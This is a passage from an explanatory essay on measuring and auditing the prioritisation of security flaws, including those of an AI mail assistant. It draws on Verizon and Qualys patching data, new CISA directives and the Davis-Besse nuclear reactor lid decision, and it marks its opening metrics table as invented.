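Five measures would cover most of what she needs. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Definition | First six months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to mitigation | Days from the first report of a flaw to a retest showing that the remedy works | Median of 4 days for flaws the team has closed |
| Reviews on schedule | Share of accepted risks due for review that someone reviewed by the due date | 18 of 20 |
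| Incidents from low-ranked flaws | Share of incidents that came from flaws the team had ranked low | 4 of 5 |
| Forecasts against outcomes | How often events happened, compared with the probabilities analysts gave them | 9 of 40 events that analysts had each put at 10% |
| Changes that reopened a decision | Share of new model versions, tools, user groups and attacks that led to a fresh review | 4 of 4 |

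The median time to close a flaw leaves out every flaw that is still open. If a team closed five flaws in 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 days and five others have been open for more than 90, the median is four days even though half the flaws remain open. The share still open after a fixed time, here 50% at 90 days, is harder to distort. Teams can also make their times look shorter by not opening a ticket until someone is free to work on it, or by closing it once an untested filter is in place.

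Completing 18 of 20 reviews is a good rate unless the two missing ones concern the largest risks. Reviewers may also renew everything without checking it. If they finished all 18 in an afternoon and changed nothing, an auditor should ask which tests anyone repeated.

The ranking may still be sound even though four of the five incidents came from low-ranked flaws. Suppose the team had ranked 100 flaws low and ten high, and each incident came from a different flaw. Then 4% of the low-ranked flaws caused an incident, compared with 10% of the high-ranked ones, as a good ranking would predict. The team has also repaired many of the high-ranked flaws, which lowers their incident rate and makes a good ranking look worse. Incidents from unrecorded flaws need a separate count, because they show how well the team searches for flaws, not how well it ranks them.

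If the 40 forecasts were sound, about four events should have happened. If the events were also independent, nine or more would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so the analysts were probably too optimistic. Leaks are too rare for this check, but the team can instead forecast the inputs to its estimate, such as how many malicious messages arrive in a month and what share of bad drafts the clerk stops. Analysts should write down which safeguards each forecast assumes, because the company may act on a warning and prevent the predicted event.

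A perfect score on reopened decisions may mean only that nobody noticed the other changes. The supplier may have updated the model without announcing it, or a salesperson may have connected the assistant to a calendar. An auditor should count the changes in the software's logs and compare the total with the company's register. New attacks don't appear in those logs until someone uses them, so a named person also has to follow the published research.

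### How fast organisations fix what they rank first

For ordinary software flaws, large datasets record what organisations do with a priority list. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses data from October 2024 to November 2025, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Many articles repeat this figure, including Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

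Verizon also found that the median time to fix a KEV flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43. CIS's *Security Stagflation* repeats those numbers as a mean, but a few flaws left open for years raise a mean far more than a median.

Verizon's wording suggests that it counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has fixed every copy, so the 26% does not mean that 74% of vulnerable machines stayed vulnerable. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each of one flaw on one machine. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys's Abbasi (2026) reports that about 9% of these instances remain open in the long run. Both figures can be right under Verizon's apparent definition. If each copy independently had a 9% chance of staying open, an organisation with the flaw on 14 machines would fix all of them only 27% of the time.

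The choice of measure changes the story in other ways:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Instances still open 28 days after KEV listing (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Median time from detection to closure of an instance (Qualys) | 9 days | 9 days |
| Instances to fix (Qualys) | 296 million | 527 million |
| Instances closed by day 28 (calculated from Qualys) | 216 million | 343 million |

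A manager could use this table to argue that performance fell, stayed the same or rose by more than half. The workload clearly grew. In Verizon's data too, the median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than the year before.

Organisations treat KEV flaws as the most urgent. Research that FIRST cites in support of EPSS found that firms fix between 5% and 20% of known flaws of all kinds in a month. Even for KEV instances, organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% in the first week, according to a passage from Verizon's full report in runZero's *Beyond bugs*. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a limit for processes that depend on people. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. However, Qualys sells automated repair, and four years of data showing that a rate has not improved do not show that it cannot improve.

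#### CISA's directives

Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, the June 2026 directive with the three-day deadlines, is now in force for US federal agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that it revoked BOD 19-02, which covered systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, which had set deadlines for KEV entries since 2021. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Verizon's data end seven months before the new directive and come mostly from organisations that neither it nor BOD 22-01 binds, so the fall to 26% does not show whether either directive works.

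#### Changed behaviour and reduced harm

A KEV listing seems to change what organisations do. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for unpatched systems, reported in 2024 that the median KEV flaw took about six months to fix, compared with more than 20 months for other flaws. Some of that difference must come from publicity, because a flaw that criminals are using also makes the news. In 2025, organisations also fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to KEV, 30% more than in 2024, although Abbasi calculates that the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

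None of this shows that harm fell. Verizon found that software flaws were the most common way in for attackers, accounting for 31% of breaches, while stolen credentials fell to 13%. These are shares of breaches, so one can rise because another falls. They also don't show whether organisations that rank their flaws well suffer fewer breaches.

A controlled comparison would assign companies at random to different ranking methods and count the break-ins. Verizon and Qualys only observed what organisations chose to do. Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison of CVSS with EPSS held the budget constant, but it replayed past data and counted KEV listings instead of losses. A randomised trial would have to be very large. If 2% of companies suffered a break-in each year and a better method cut that to 1.5%, researchers would need about 11,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

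### Davis-Besse

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reconstructs in detail a decision about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The case shows how a single decision can go wrong, which statistics on patching can't show.

A reactor of this type has a steel lid six inches thick, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. In 2001 cracked nozzles were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had already been found to have cracked,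 leaking nozzles.

#### The decision to wait

The NRC had no specific guidance for this kind of decision, so its staff used the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met the principle of complying with regulations but failed the other four. The required inspections left the insulation on the lid, so nobody could confirm that defence in depth and the safety margins were intact, and nobody was monitoring the nozzles adequately. The estimated increase in risk was nearly unacceptable and very uncertain. NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes what appears to be a staff checklist with an estimated increase in core damage frequency of between 1.1 and 130 in a million per year.

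The NRC drafted a shutdown order, and at the end of November it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The staff did value the operator, but the NRC later learned that this person would also have other duties. The agency accepted the offer within days of receiving it.

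Its risk estimate multiplied two numbers. The chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a medium-sized leak was 0.02 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core was 0.0027. The product is 54 in a million per year. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC arrived at about 5 in a million. (Multiplying by seven fifty-seconds actually gives 7.)

#### What the estimate left out

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February and on 7 March found a pineapple-sized hole in its lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

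The NRC's estimate covered cracks that could eject a nozzle but omitted corrosion. Staff believed that leaking coolant flashed into steam and left dry, harmless crystals. In a 1994 internal memo, the agency had accepted that a leak could corrode the lid, but it did not consider this a short-term concern because the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the nozzle had most probably been leaking for six to eight years. The corrosion had therefore become an urgent problem, but nobody had reconsidered the agency's earlier conclusion.

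Inspectors knew of acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters but did not recognise what these signs meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less. The limit on unexplained leaks was one gallon a minute, 40 times the estimated rate of the leak that made the hole.

In 2005 the NRC estimated that the plant's condition had added about a 1 in 170 chance of core damage over the year before the discovery. This estimate is not comparable with the seven-week figure because it covers a full year and two further defects. Those defects could have let debris clog the sump that recirculates cooling water after a leak, and wreck the high-pressure pumps. The largest contribution, about 0.5%, came from a sequence in which the lid suffered a large break (3%), the sump clogged (20%) and operators failed to overcome the clog (80%). The damaged lid alone added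 a chance of more than 1 in 10,000, compared with the 1 in 18,500 a year that the NRC had calculated in 2001.

#### The dispute over the principles

GAO concluded that the NRC's process lacked credibility. It could not determine how the agency had decided that the failed principles were met, because the NRC kept no record of its key meetings and explained its decision only a year later. The NRC's Inspector General had found that the agency made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute it.

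The discovery shows that defence in depth had failed, since one of the barriers against a release of radiation was almost gone. The breach of the principle that someone must monitor the effects was more avoidable. The NRC (2004) replied to GAO that monitoring was irrelevant to a decision lasting only six weeks. But without a view of the lid, the agency also could not support its claims about barriers and margins.

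GAO compared the annual figure of 54 in a million with the guide's limit of 10 in a million and found it far too high. The NRC replied that it had never considered letting the plant run for another year, and that 5 in a million was within the guide's limits. Seven weeks do carry less risk than a year, but averaging a temporary risk over a year would allow a plant to run for one week at 50 times the limit. It would also allow a series of short extensions that each meet the limit but together break it.

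The NRC's other main defence was that it depends on plant owners for complete and accurate information and had understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid. It added that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same hole. Both points have some merit, and the delay did not cause the corrosion. But the plant ran for seven more weeks with a damaged lid, and the NRC had relied on the company that stood to lose most from a shutdown.

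At first the NRC also rejected GAO's call for guidance on shutdown decisions, arguing that its rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations. It later agreed that it had not documented the decision properly, and in 2005 it introduced a procedure for urgent issues that its existing processes did not cover. GAO has since closed all five of its recommendations as implemented.

### Signs an auditor can look for

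Several of the failures at Davis-Besse also occur in ordinary lists of software flaws, where they leave traces:

| Failure | Sign in the records | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff adjust scores to meet a deadline | Ratings fall just before the deadline, with no new test or change to the system | Have someone rate a sample again without seeing the old scores |
| A temporary acceptance becomes permanent | Managers renew it repeatedly, and nobody has scheduled the repair | Add up the risk since the first approval |
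| Staff read missing data as low risk | Blank fields count as zero, or "no incidents" appears where nobody keeps logs | Ask for the evidence behind ten low ratings |
| Nobody owns the risk | The record names a department, a supplier or someone who has left | Phone the owner and ask what would make them act |

Honest raters also change their ratings, but in the CVSS survey they raised them about as often as they lowered them. If both directions are equally likely, the chance that at least 13 of 14 changes in the week before a deadline are downward is about one in a thousand.

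Agencies could avoid the short deadlines in CISA's new directive by falsely recording a system as not exposed to the public internet. Tenable, a security vendor, calculates that taking a system off the public internet can move 76.7% of CVEs from the short deadlines to the group that agencies may defer. Disconnecting the system reduces its risk, but changing only the "exposed" field does not. An auditor can detect a false entry by trying to reach the system from outside.

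Renewals hide risk in the same way as the NRC's averaging. Suppose the mail company's manager accepts a 0.5% monthly chance of a leak for three months while waiting for a better filter, which is a total chance of about 1.5%. After four three-month renewals, the total is about 7%, though nobody has approved that figure.

Missing data are the hardest of these to notice, because the record looks clean. A mail assistant without logs has no recorded incidents, even if it has leaked many threads. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all the nozzles, and the NRC left corrosion out of its risk estimate, in effect treating that risk as zero.

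AI flaws easily end up without an owner. The supplier may see prompt injection as the customer's problem, while the customer waits for a better model. The record should name one person in the company with the authority to cut the assistant's permissions and enough time to do it, which the operator at Davis-Besse did not have.

### Faster discovery and the monthly review

This year's surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws did not cause the fall from 38% to 26%, because Verizon's data predate the surge, as Help Net Security points out. Verizon did observe attackers using AI, but mostly to speed up familiar work. The median attacker used AI for 15 documented techniques, but less than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques that were rare in existing malware.

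Since then, the number of reports has itself become a problem, according to participants in the CVE Program's July forum. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, links the backlog to the closure of programmes that took in bug reports, including HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the programme for the data-transfer tool cURL. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on both the number of flaws and the time left to fix them.

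Less time and more flaws affect a monthly review differently. If flaws appear at random times, the share that a team even looks at before the first attack depends on how often it meets:

| Time from publication to first attack | Monthly review | Weekly review | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 days | 10% | 43% | 100% |

Even with a daily review, an attacker who needs three days would usually succeed before the repair was finished, because closing an instance takes a median of nine days.

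Meeting more often does not reduce the number of new flaws. A team that can fix 20 flaws a month keeps up with 18 new ones. If the number of new flaws rises by half, to 27, the backlog grows by seven a month, or 84 a year, however often the team meets to rank them. To stop that growth, the team has to accept more risks, fix flaws faster or run less software.

Verizon and Qualys share much of the data but disagree about how much has to change. Verizon wants "refinement, not revolution", with more attention to the basics. Abbasi, for Qualys, argues that manual repair has reached its limit and that software should find and fix urgent flaws automatically. For routine patches that staff can easily reverse, the figures support Abbasi. The case for automation is weaker where a bad patch could stop a factory or a hospital system, and Abbasi's post gives no figures on how often automated repairs cause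 new faults.

A company can keep its monthly meeting for decisions that need discussion, such as renewing the acceptance of a risk or adding a permission. Urgent cases need rules that managers have agreed in advance. At the mail company, whoever is on duty could stop the assistant from sending mail as soon as the logs show a new attack getting past the filter. Clerks would answer the mail for a day or two, and managers would decide at the next meeting whether to restore the permission.
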